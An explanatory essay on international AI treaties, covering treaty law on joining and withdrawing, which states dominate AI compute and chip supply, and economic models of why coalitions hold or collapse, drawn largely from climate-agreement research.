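# Coalition durability and AI treaties: why members leave, and how enforcement is traded away

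## Why does an AI treaty depend on the states that made it?

An AI treaty would be a written agreement between states to limit or oversee the development of advanced AI. Proposals usually concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many would restrict compute, the processing power used to train and run those models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats a cap on training compute as the standard case. The states that accept an agreement's obligations, or negotiate to accept them together, form a coalition.

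No higher authority governs the states that make an AI treaty. If a powerful member no longer wants the treaty, the others can argue, bargain or retaliate, but they cannot order it to keep complying. The treaty therefore lasts about as long as its most important members prefer it to the alternatives.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

States make treaties under a common rulebook, the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties by the United Nations' count. Its reach extends beyond those parties because, according to the International Trade Centre's guide to the convention, it codifies customary law, the rules that states already treat as binding through settled practice. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state without that state's consent.

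States normally join a treaty in stages, which the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains for governments. A state's representative first signs the text, but for most treaties among many states, signing alone does not make the state a party. It only has to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, even that duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join.

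The government next ratifies the treaty by depositing a formal document that accepts the obligations. The time between signing and ratification lets it win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty calls for, and there is generally no deadline. A vote in the national parliament is not enough, because the state commits itself to other states only when it deposits the document. A state that never signed can often accede instead, which has the same effect in one step.

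The last stage is entry into force, when the treaty becomes law between its parties. Negotiators usually write the conditions for this into the text. If they don't, the treaty enters into force only when every negotiating state has consented to be bound. An AI treaty that required ratification by both the United States and China would bind no state until both had ratified it. Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges every party to perform it in good faith, and Article 27 bars parties from using domestic law to justify not performing it.

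### Why nobody can compel a major power

The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction. States can accept it in advance for legal disputes in general, and seventy-five had done so when Iceland joined them in February 2026, according to the American Society of International Law's *International Law in Brief* (2026). The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the UN Security Council with a current entry on the United Nations' list of *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*. The American and French declarations have ended, and China and Russia do not appear. A treaty can also include a clause that sends disputes to the court, but states have to accept that clause too.

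Winning a case does not guarantee compliance either. Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, a state whose opponent ignores a judgment can turn to the Security Council, which may act if it thinks action necessary. Article 27 requires the concurring votes of all five permanent members for any non-procedural decision, which gives each of them a veto. A party to a dispute must abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Article 94.

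Nicaragua ran into this problem in 1986, after the court ruled against the United States for supporting armed rebels and interfering with shipping. The United States had refused to take part in the proceedings. It then vetoed a draft resolution calling for full and immediate compliance with the ruling, according to Security Council Report's entry on *S/18428*.

States can still punish a breach with sanctions or by dropping their own side of the bargain, but it is doubtful how much this would influence a great power. Finke assumes, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that members have no technical means of switching off one another's AI infrastructure, and concludes that the main reason to comply would be the damage to a violator's reputation. That damage matters only if the violator still wants to trade and deal with the other states, which Finke regards as uncertain if it has advanced AI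 and they do not. That leaves a self-enforcing agreement, which each member prefers to keep given how the others would respond to a breach.

### Staying out, cheating and leaving

A coalition can lose a state's cooperation in three ways. First, the state may never join. India, Pakistan and Israel did not sign the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, so it places no duties on them. Second, the state may join and then defect, meaning that it breaks the rules openly or in secret. Moscow did this when it ran a programme forbidden by the Biological Weapons Convention, as the Russian president Boris Yeltsin later admitted. Third, the state may withdraw by the legal route, as North Korea did from the non-proliferation treaty in 2003.

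The differences matter because the other members get different amounts of warning. Everybody can see who has not joined. Defection can stay hidden for years, while the other members go on restraining themselves without getting the same restraint in return. Withdrawal is public and normally comes with notice, but the state is free of its obligations once the notice period ends. States can also disagree about whether a member has withdrawn or defected. North Korea says it has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many parties do not recognise its withdrawal, and the United States treats it as a violator.

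The Vienna Convention's remedy for defection is mostly to let the other parties stop cooperating. Under Article 60, if one state commits a material breach, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the other parties may suspend or end the treaty if they all agree. A party that the breach especially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. If the breach radically changes the position of every party, any of the others may suspend its own obligations. That last rule would probably apply to a cap on frontier AI, since one state's secret training run could defeat the purpose of everyone else's restraint. The other states could then lawfully respond to cheating by suspending their own limits, which could end the cap.

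### The law of exit

Three articles of the Vienna Convention govern most departures:

- Article 54 lets a party withdraw as the treaty itself provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
- Article 56 deals with treaties that contain no exit clause. A party may not leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to go, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice.
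- Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, on narrow terms. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach brought about.

Finke suggests that an AI treaty would most plausibly meet the terms of Article 62 if an outside state gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. But anyone negotiating an AI treaty today foresees that event, so a state would struggle to call it unforeseen, as Article 62 requires. A government that wants protection against it would do better to insist on an explicit exit clause.

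The legal limits on withdrawal may not hold in practice. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, writing in Good Authority in 2026, know of no case in which an international organisation refused to let a member leave, even where its founding treaty was silent on withdrawal. Article 65 lets other parties object to a withdrawal under the convention's rules, but an objection leads only to negotiation or another peaceful procedure, and no one can make the state stay in the meantime.

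A notice period is the time between a state's announcement that it will withdraw and the withdrawal taking effect. During that time the state must still meet all its obligations, and under Article 68 it can take back its notice. North Korea gave notice to leave the non-proliferation treaty in 1993 and took it back before the period ran out. The remaining members can use the period to bargain with the departing state or prepare to continue without it.

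The notice a state must give before withdrawing varies a good deal between treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months and the Paris Agreement on climate change a year. For an AI limit, Finke proposes four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, so that a member can leave before an outsider with newly acquired chips overtakes it. This protects the departing state, but the states that stay would want longer notice, especially if they had dismantled or mothballed anything in reliance on the treaty.

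### Depth, breadth, verification and enforcement

Suppose the residents of an apartment building share one heating bill and agree to use less heat. The depth of their agreement is how much it changes what they would otherwise do. A limit of 18 degrees in January is deep, while a ban on heating in July is shallow because few would have used heat then anyway. Breadth is the number of households that sign up. Verification is how they check who complies, in this case by reading each apartment's meter monthly. An enforcement provision sets a consequence for a breach, such as a 50-euro charge for any household over the limit.

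A resident who refuses to sign is free riding, because they still pay a smaller share of a smaller bill thanks to the neighbours. Free riding also shows why depth and breadth tend to conflict, which economists have studied formally. Each degree off the thermostat gives one more household a reason to stay out. Every state could sign a compute limit set far above anything that developers plan to use, but like the July ban, it would change nothing.

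### Reading the political health of a coalition

The law describes how a state may leave, but it gives little idea of when a state will want to. Judging that requires looking at the coalition's political health, which an outside observer can assess by checking five things.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe states as weighing the benefits of belonging to an international organisation, such as shared information, against their contributions, their lost freedom of action and the suspicion that others are free riding. Anyone can see whether members pay their dues and use what the organisation offers. In an AI treaty, the largest gain would be a rival's restraint. A member can count that restraint as a gain only if it can see it, so trustworthy verification is part of the benefit.

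A treaty's durability also depends on how close its members' aims are, which shows in their votes and official positions. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report in Good Authority that, across 534 formal organisations, governments were significantly more likely to withdraw once their preferences had moved away from the organisation's average. Their data exclude treaties without a permanent headquarters, so applying the result to an AI treaty is an inference, though a reasonable one. Two states might sign the same compute limit because one fears losing control of AI and the other fears mass unemployment, and progress on either problem would make their aims diverge.

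Legislatures, opinion polls and lobbying show how much support a treaty has at home. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a policy group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. It expects firms that bear compliance costs to lobby their governments against joining if foreign competitors stay outside. Angry speeches are not a reliable sign that a state will leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that countries with populist leaders may complain more about international organisations but do not leave them at a higher rate.

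An observer can also look at how members responded to the last breach. Article 60 permits a response but doesn't require one, so a state considering a violation will learn more from what members did in the past than from the text.

The last sign is how attractive the options outside the treaty have become. The MIRI team's worst case is a state that believes it can reach superintelligence before anyone can stop it and decides to try. But states in decline are a danger too, and were more likely to withdraw in von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data. For AI, the outside options depend largely on who has the best models and who can get the chips.

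### Which states an AI treaty cannot do without

An indispensable member is a state without which an agreement cannot achieve its purpose. Treaty law has no special rule for losing one. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty among many states normally stays in force even if its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect. If the United States left a treaty limiting frontier AI, the treaty could remain valid while restraining almost none of the developers it was written for.

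On the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7% between the two countries' top models, based on Stanford University's annual AI Index. The figures are compatible, because a small difference in scores can still take months to close. Both support the MIRI Technical Governance Team's argument that if the United States stopped alone, the country in second place would catch up and carry on. The average lead is also shorter than the minimum of twelve months' notice that Article 56 sets for withdrawing from treaties without an exit clause.

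The two countries are much further apart in hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The supply chain for this hardware has very few firms at each step.

| Step | What it involves | Who dominates it | Home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Drawing up the chip's circuits | Nvidia | United States |
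| Fabrication | Making the processor from the design | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Lithography | Building the extreme-ultraviolet machines that etch the smallest transistors | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Memory | Making the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits Nvidia with over 60% of the world's AI compute and TSMC with fabricating almost every leading AI chip. The MIRI team accordingly names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key members alongside the United States and China, and South Korea's memory makers give it a strong claim to be included. These smaller states matter because, if one of them stayed outside the coalition, a non-party could buy from it what the coalition was trying to withhold.

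China is trying to build every step of AI chip production at home. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory and, according to Epoch, is stuck with an older generation of manufacturing processes. Smuggling has filled part of the gap. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors had reached China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median figure is roughly a third of the country's total compute.

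So control of the chip supply chain is strong but has gaps, and it may not last. The MIRI team concedes that better algorithms and hardware developed outside a coalition would reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs, although it thinks a state with little compute would take many years to overcome the coalition's advantage this way. For now, any of the few governments in the table, or China's, could seriously damage an AI treaty by refusing to join or by leaving, which gives each of them strong bargaining power over the terms.

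## How many states can hold a demanding agreement together?

Economists have worked on this question since the early 1990s, mostly with pollution treaties in mind. In their simplest model, only three states can hold a demanding agreement together, however many states there are and however serious the problem. That number depends on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning applies to any agreement in which each member bears the burden of its own restraint and everyone benefits.

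### Why the simplest model stops at three

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a review of the economics of climate agreements, derives the result from a two-stage game. Each state first decides whether to join. The members then choose the efforts that maximise their combined payoff, while each state outside maximises its own. Effort means restraint beyond what a state would choose for its own sake, so an outsider's effort is zero.

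All the states are identical. A state that makes effort x pays bx²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the one before, and it gains c from every unit of effort that another state makes. Its payoff is:

−bx²/2 + c × (the total effort of all other states)

Suppose m states have joined. The rest is a comparison of two payoffs.

1. **Effort.** One more unit from a member is worth c to each of the m − 1 other members, and costs the member who makes it bx. The coalition raises effort until the two sides balance, at x = (m − 1)c/b.
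2. **Staying.** A member pays for its own effort and benefits from the efforts of the m − 1 others. That comes to (c²/b) × (m − 1)²/2.
3. **Leaving.** A state that leaves pays nothing. The m − 1 states that remain have one fewer member to consider, so each lowers its effort to (m − 2)c/b. The leaver gets (c²/b) × (m − 1)(m − 2).

Staying is at least as good as leaving if (m − 1)/2 is at least m − 2, which is true only when m is 3 or less. With b and c both set to 1, the payoffs look like this:

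| Members | Effort by each | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 40.5 | 72 |

A state that leaves a coalition of four saves 4.5 in costs and loses 3, because each of the three remaining members does one unit less. In a coalition of ten, it saves 40.5 and loses only 9. The cost of membership grows with the square of the coalition's size, while the loss from leaving grows roughly in proportion to the size itself.

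The parameters b and c drop out because the payoffs from staying and from leaving both contain the factor c²/b. If the harm from pollution doubled, members would double their efforts, and both payoffs would quadruple. So in this model a more serious problem does not produce a larger coalition.

Harstad credits the result to several papers, including one by Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Barrett used two models, one of them a repeated game, and found in both that agreements could do little to improve on no cooperation when many countries share a resource. The table shows that in a world of ten states, a coalition of three makes a total effort of 6, compared with 90 under full cooperation.

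Real treaties often have far more than three members, which some economists call the paradox of international agreements. One reason is that large treaties tend to require little. Another is that the figure of three depends on particular cost and benefit curves, and Harstad notes that other curves can support larger coalitions. But Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, reviewed studies that used data on actual economies and found that, without penalties for outsiders, stable coalitions were still small and cut emissions little more than states would have separately.

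### What changes when states meet again

In the model above, each state chooses once. Members of a real treaty deal with each other year after year, so they can respond to cheating by withdrawing their own cooperation. Harstad repeats the same game indefinitely and assumes that any breach permanently ends all effort.

In the coalition of ten, a member that complies gets 40.5 every period. If it secretly makes no effort for one period while the other nine still make an effort of 9 each, it gets 81, twice as much. This is also more than the 72 it would get by leaving, because the others don't reduce their effort until they notice, after which it gets nothing.

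Whether a state gains by cheating depends on the discount factor, δ, which is how much it values a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now. A state that cheats gains an extra 40.5 now and loses 40.5 in every later period. Those losses are worth 40.5 × δ/(1 − δ) now, so complying is at least as good as cheating if δ is at least 1/2. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the coalition, so sufficiently patient states could sustain full effort with ten members or with two hundred.

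That assumes the others always notice a breach. If they detect one only with probability q, the expected loss shrinks in proportion, and δ must be at least 1/(1 + q). A 50% chance of detection raises the requirement to 0.67, and a 10% chance raises it to 0.91.

It also assumes that the punishment lasts for ever. If cooperation resumes after T periods, full effort requires

q × (δ + δ² + … + δ^T) ≥ 1.

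A one-period punishment never meets this condition, even when detection is certain, because the cheating state gains 40.5 now and loses the same amount later, when it counts for less. With certain detection, two periods are enough if δ is at least about 0.62. Weaker detection requires longer punishments, because T must exceed 1/q. If members catch one breach in ten, a ten-period punishment is still too short, however patient the states are.

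A coalition that cannot meet these conditions can ask its members for less. If δ is 1/2 and punishment is permanent, certain detection sustains full effort, while a 50% chance of detection sustains two-thirds of it. Better verification therefore lets a coalition demand more of its members, in addition to catching cheats.

For AI, the natural length of a period is the time the other members need to discover a breach and respond. If that would take years, a government weighs an immediate gain from cheating against a distant loss. The model may also overstate how durable the treaty would be, because it assumes that the gain from cheating stops when the punishment starts. A government that carried out a forbidden training run could still have the resulting AI system after the punishment began.

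### Would the others carry out the punishment?

The threat in the repeated game is that if one state cheats, all ten will give up 40.5 each. But once a state has cheated, the other nine do better by continuing without it, which gives them 32 each. The cheat then gets 72 as a free rider, more than it got as a compliant member, so states again have a reason to cheat.

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1997) builds this objection into its model. A threat is credible only if the states that must carry it out could not all do better by dropping it. Suppose that, in the simplest version of the model, cooperating costs a state 100 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of d. After one state defects, the others will stop cooperating only if continuing would leave them no better off than stopping.

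With three states, two remain after a defection, so d can be at most 50. Full cooperation then gives each of the three a net gain of up to 50. With 200 states, 199 remain, so d can be at most about 0.5. Each state then makes a net gain of at most about 0.5 for an outlay of 100. In this model, almost the whole world can sustain full cooperation only on problems where cooperation achieves very little.

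Barrett also argues that the hard part is keeping states in, and that an agreement that can do this can also secure compliance. A member that cheats can harm the others no more than it would by leaving, so a punishment that deters leaving will also deter cheating. Harstad thinks compliance is arguably harder to secure than participation, because a member that cheats keeps benefiting from the others' full effort until they find out. Barrett's argument depends on a breach being as easy to see as a departure. Breaches of a limit on AI training would not be that easy to see until inspectors could reliably find large hidden projects, so for now it is safer to plan on Harstad's view.

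### If one departure would set off others

In the first model, a state that leaves a coalition of ten expects the other nine to keep cooperating. A farsighted state would take into account that a coalition of nine is also unstable.

In a coalition of five, again with b and c equal to 1, each member gets 8. If one leaves, the remaining four are unstable, so another follows and three are left. The first state to leave then benefits from only three states making an effort of 2 each, so it gets 6 and would have done better to stay. This makes a coalition of five stable. A coalition of six is unstable because a member could leave, the other five would stay together, and it would get 20 instead of 12.5.

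*Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) develops a fuller version in which states that break away can form their own coalitions. All states cooperate when there are 3, 5, 8, 13 or 20 of them, and at certain larger numbers. In between, the group splits unevenly, with six states dividing into five and one, and seven into five and two. The largest coalition always contains more than half the states, so the outcome is never as bad as everyone acting alone.

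*International environmental agreements* (Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, 2015) also finds that agreements could be much larger than earlier models allowed if groups of states can join or leave together and anticipate how others would react.

These results make a good case against a limit of three states, but a weaker case for relying on foresight. Ray and Vohra assume that states can sign binding agreements and that a coalition cannot change its membership once it has formed. Their result is also sensitive to the number of states. Eight states would all cooperate, but if there were nine, one could stay out and benefit from the cooperation of the other eight. A government deciding whether to leave an AI treaty would have to predict which states would follow it out, and it could easily convince itself that none would.

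### Minimum participation clauses

A treaty can spell out what happens if a state stays out. Many environmental treaties take effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified them. If a treaty among the ten states requires all ten to ratify, a state that refuses gets 0 instead of 72, because there is no treaty to free-ride on. Joining gives it 40.5, so it joins.

It is less obvious why states that hope to free ride would agree to such a clause. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) uses a model in which the states choose the minimum themselves. They choose one that binds, and the clause holds together a coalition of some of the states.

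The clause has the same weakness as a permanent punishment. If one state refuses to join, the nine others would rather rewrite the treaty and get 32 each than abandon it. Whether the holdout believes they would keep the original membership requirement depends on how slow and difficult a new negotiation would be.

An entry condition alone also doesn't prevent later departures. A state could ratify the treaty, wait for it to enter into force and then leave, and the treaty would normally survive. To discourage this, the text would have to say that the limits lapse if membership falls below the minimum. In an AI treaty that named the United States and China, such a clause would mostly state what everyone already expected, that the limits would lapse if either country left.

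### How the length of a contract affects who joins

States that expect to renegotiate a climate agreement soon have a reason to invest less in cutting emissions. A country that has already built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to accept a tighter limit in the next round. A country that expects this pressure builds fewer wind farms. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a long agreement avoids it by fixing the limits in advance.

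*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) finds that the low investment caused by short agreements can help hold a large coalition together. In the paper's model, members choose how long the agreement will last after they see who has joined. If every expected member has joined, they sign for a long time. If one state is missing, they may sign for a single period in the hope that it will join later, and during that period they invest no more than they would without an agreement. The missing state then has less investment to free-ride on, which makes staying out less attractive.

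The effect can be large. Harstad's formulas allow up to 21 members if δ is 0.9 and the costs of adding green capacity and of saving energy rise equally fast. If the cost of green capacity rises 1.5 times as fast as the cost of saving energy, the maximum falls to six, and it approaches three as investment becomes even more expensive. The threat also has to be believable. In a very large coalition, one absentee matters so little that the rest would rather sign a long agreement without it.

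Other models differ in how much of this depends on the hold-up problem. Harstad's review cites work by Eichner and Kollenbach in which a different order of events removes the problem and the coalition shrinks again. Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, get large coalitions for another reason. In their model, a single deviation delays the whole long-term agreement, which leaves every state worse off, including the one that deviated.

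In all these models, a member's absence changes what the others do. An AI treaty that any member could leave at four months' notice, as Finke proposes, would weaken this effect. Even while every member was still in, they could reasonably hesitate to convert data centres or pay for inspection equipment that might be useless within months.

### Climate clubs

The penalties discussed so far all involve doing less about the shared problem, so they also hurt the states that impose them. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, proposes a trade penalty instead. Members of a climate club would keep a minimum price on carbon emissions, using any policy they liked, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A modest tariff can benefit the states that charge it, so they have no reason to waive it.

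Nordhaus gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join when every other high-income country has joined and the carbon price is $25 a tonne. Joining leaves it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4% tariff.

Nordhaus then simulated 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, and found that higher carbon prices required higher tariffs to get regions to join. No region joined when the tariff was zero. A 3% tariff was enough to secure all the potential gains at $25 a tonne, and 5% secured nearly all of them at $50. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in. With middling tariffs, aiming for $100 led to a lower average carbon price than aiming for $50, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff.

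The simulations assume that outsiders do not retaliate, which is doubtful for major trading powers. Hagen and Schneider (2021) allowed for retaliation and found that tariffs helped only if the club was already large when it introduced them, and that the club needed both Europe and the United States.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, are more hopeful. Their model also lets outsiders retaliate, but the founders choose the highest carbon price that every state will accept, and all states end up joining. How high that price can be depends on who the founders are:

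- The European Union alone achieves 33% of the best possible cut in emissions.
- With the United States as a second founder, the price can reach $53 a tonne, which delivers about 45%.
- With China as well, it can reach $89 and deliver 68%.

Taxing imports for their carbon content, without using the tax as a threat, delivers only 3.4%. The two studies differ on whether a club can start small, but in both its success depends on a few large economies. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, a small club can bring in the rest of the world because it requires less of other countries.

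In *Tiered Climate Clubs*, Iverson (2024) proposes relaxing the terms for some members instead. The United States and the European Union form a first tier, and other countries avoid tariffs by matching a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price. In Iverson's model, this reduces emissions four and a half times as much as no coordination does.

Trade law is a further obstacle. Nordhaus accepts that a uniform tariff would appear to conflict with existing treaties and wants governments to amend them to include a ban on retaliation. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a design meant to comply with current World Trade Organization rules by accepting any regulatory approach to cutting emissions. The paper predicts that a WTO panel would uphold the design but acknowledges that it raises unsettled legal questions.

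An AI club could use tariffs too, or it could restrict access to advanced chips. Chip restrictions are clearly relevant to the treaty's purpose, but tariffs work in Nordhaus's model because the state charging them can profit, whereas a state that refuses to sell chips loses the sale. The threat of restrictions would also have little force against the United States, which designs most of the chips, and would weaken against China as its own chip industry improves. Chip restrictions therefore look better suited to recruiting third countries than to keeping the two indispensable members.

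### Does restraint on AI add up?

The models described so far assume that what matters is the sum of all states' efforts. This assumption suits climate change, where a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but it is less clear that it suits AI.

In *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, Caparrós and Finus compare problems where the sum of all efforts counts with two other cases. In a best-shot problem, only the largest effort counts, as when one country finds a cure for a disease and everybody can use it. In a weakest-link problem, only the smallest effort counts, as when towns on a flood plain are protected only up to the height of the lowest dyke and building the others higher adds no protection.

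A treaty to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI system looks a lot like the dyke, because the restraint of nine states achieves little if a tenth builds the system. That changes the temptation to leave. In the additive model, the state that left a coalition of ten collected 72 from the efforts of the others. In a weakest-link problem, a state that drops its own effort to zero reduces everyone's protection to zero, including its own. It no longer has to hold back, but it can't free-ride on the others' efforts.

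Caparrós and Finus show that identical states facing a weakest-link problem need no coordinated policy, since each is willing to match the others' effort. This result depends on what states expect of each other. Matching a low level of effort is also an equilibrium, because a government that expects the others to do less has no reason to keep its own effort high.

Agreements are harder to sustain when states differ. The state that cares least sets the level of commitment for everyone, and without payments between members, no coalition that improves on the uncoordinated outcome is stable. With well-designed payments, at least one such coalition is stable, but the differences between states that make it stable also leave it with little to gain.

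In an AI treaty, the state that cares least might be one whose government thinks the dangers are exaggerated, or one that expects to win the race. The others would have to compensate it for restraint, perhaps with money, chips or access to the permitted models. Economists disagree about whether payments hold coalitions together. Dutta and Mateen (2025) find that a climate club has at most three members without payments, half of all countries when members can pay non-members, and possibly every country when non-members can pay as well.

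Nordhaus warns that payments encourage members to betray each other. If three states share a gain of 300 equally, someone can split them by offering two of them 110 each and the third 80, and any new division can be broken up the same way. But this example assumes that two of the three states are enough to make a deal. No majority could set a useful AI limit without both the United States and China, so the warning applies less to them than to the smaller members.

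The comparison with a dyke also has limits. If every large training run carries its own chance of disaster, the risks add up, and restraint by nine states is worth having even if a tenth carries on. Research into making AI safe is closer to best-shot, since one country's discovery could protect the rest if it were shared. And none of these models includes the advantage of being the only state with advanced AI, which becomes more valuable the more the others hold back. A government that thinks it can build the system safely will see the others' restraint as a chance to get ahead.

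On either view, what matters is how many states can build frontier AI, and that is far fewer than might sign a treaty. In Nordhaus's simple model, countries of different sizes form pairs, the largest with the second largest, and Nordhaus suggests the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China as a possible real example. Those two states also lead in AI. A limit of two or three members would cripple a climate treaty, but an AI treaty that small could cover most of today's frontier developers. The difficulty grows as the technology spreads and more states have to join. If the treaty's success depends on the members' total restraint, each additional member makes free riding more tempting for the rest. If it depends on every member holding back, each one is another state that could make the treaty fail.

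## Does fear of a shared catastrophe keep states in?

In most of the models above, a state that holds back a little less does only a little more harm, but some dangers are more sudden. A fish stock, for example, can survive years of heavy fishing and then collapse once too few fish remain to breed. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) finds that fear of such a collapse could keep states in an agreement without punishment if they all know where the danger begins, but much less often if they don't.

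### When everyone knows where disaster begins

Barrett starts from an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues. In each group, six players received €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each had a 90% chance of losing that money. The players could not communicate, and only five of the ten groups reached the target.

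If each player pays €20, each keeps €20. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep €4. Both outcomes are stable, the second because nobody wants to pay into a pot that will fall short anyway. The players therefore have a coordination problem. They all prefer the first outcome and only need to be confident that the others are aiming for it, and a treaty can give them that confidence.

A player would lose money by leaving such a treaty. If one of the six left, the other five would do best to pay €84 between them and leave the sixth to pay the remaining €36. The sixth would then keep €4, compared with €20 for staying, while the others would keep €23.20 each. This assumes that the five can commit first, which Barrett justifies by the rule that treaties bind their parties.

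Barrett then uses a model closer to the ones above. One example has 20 countries. Making q units of restraint again costs a country q²/2, but each unit is now worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. Disaster strikes unless total restraint reaches 600 units.

1. **Keeping to the target.** Each country makes 30 units, which cost it 450. It gains 600 from the total, so it is 150 ahead.
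2. **Dropping out.** A country that cuts back to the one unit it would make for its own sake pays only 0.5 and gains 571. That leaves it 570.5 ahead, minus the cost of the disaster it has caused.
3. **Comparing the two.** Keeping to the target is better if the disaster would cost each country at least 420.5.

The countries as a group should prevent any disaster that would cost each of them 50 or more. If the cost to each is between 50 and 420.5, each country is tempted to leave the work to others. Above 420.5, the agreement is self-enforcing.

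### When the danger point is uncertain

Now suppose the countries know only that disaster begins somewhere between 590 and 610, with every point equally likely. To be safe, each has to make 30.5 units. A country that makes one unit less saves about 29.5 and raises the probability of disaster by only one in 20, instead of making it certain. The country is therefore tempted to make less unless it would lose at least 590 in the disaster. If the range is 550 to 650, one unit changes the probability by only one in 100, so the disaster has to be far worse to deter anyone.

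| Where disaster begins | Loss per country that makes prevention worthwhile for the group | Loss per country at which each keeps to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 600 | 50 | 420.5 |
| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 3,150 |

Barrett's table gives higher figures for the last two entries, 8,703 and 9,923. Those figures do not appear to follow from the paper's payoff formula, which yields the numbers here. Both sets of numbers support the conclusion that uncertainty barely changes what the group should do but greatly weakens each member's reason to do it.

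Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be makes no such difference in the model, because countries act on the average loss they expect. This result depends on Barrett's assumption that countries are not especially averse to risk. The economist Martin Weitzman assumed instead that the worst losses could be unlimited. Barrett points out that every country would then want to do all it could to prevent the disaster, whatever the others did.

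### Testing the theory in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the width of the uncertain range. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe the experiment's design in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Each player in a group of ten had €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on chips, buying up to ten at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither of which was binding, and then decided once how many chips to buy.

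Ten groups played each version. The last column below shows how much a player would lose on average by keeping back one €1 chip when the group's total was at or within the danger range.

| Chips needed | Groups that avoided the loss | Average cost of keeping back a €1 chip |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% | €15.05 |
| 145 to 155 | 40% | €1.55 |
| 140 to 160 | 0% | €0.80 |
| 135 to 165 | 0% | €0.55 |
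| 100 to 200 | 0% | €0.20 |

Groups succeeded only in the two versions where withholding a chip cost more than the euro it saved. The theory predicts this, but four groups out of ten is a small number to rely on. An earlier experiment by the same two researchers, published in 2012 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, used a modified version of the 2013 model. According to Barrett, it strongly supported the finding that uncertainty about the danger point makes cooperation fail.

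Governments may also learn more as they approach a danger, so Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a late warning helps. They put 240 people from an Australian university into groups of six and gave each player $40 to spend over ten rounds. Some groups knew they had to raise $120. The rest knew only that the target lay between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that the target lay between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range led to more cooperation and fewer catastrophes, and it did not do so reliably.

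A review of earlier experiments found that players gave roughly what they had pledged when they knew the danger point. When they didn't, they pledged less than they had proposed for the group and gave even less. Even so, players cooperated more with an uncertain danger point than with no danger point.

These games can isolate a cause, because the experimenters changed only the width of the range and cooperation changed with it. The games are a much weaker guide to how often governments would succeed. A player risks a few euros of someone else's money and answers to nobody, while a government has to deal with voters, companies and a legislature, and may gain military power by cheating. Governments can also inspect each other, impose sanctions or negotiate for years, which the players couldn't do.

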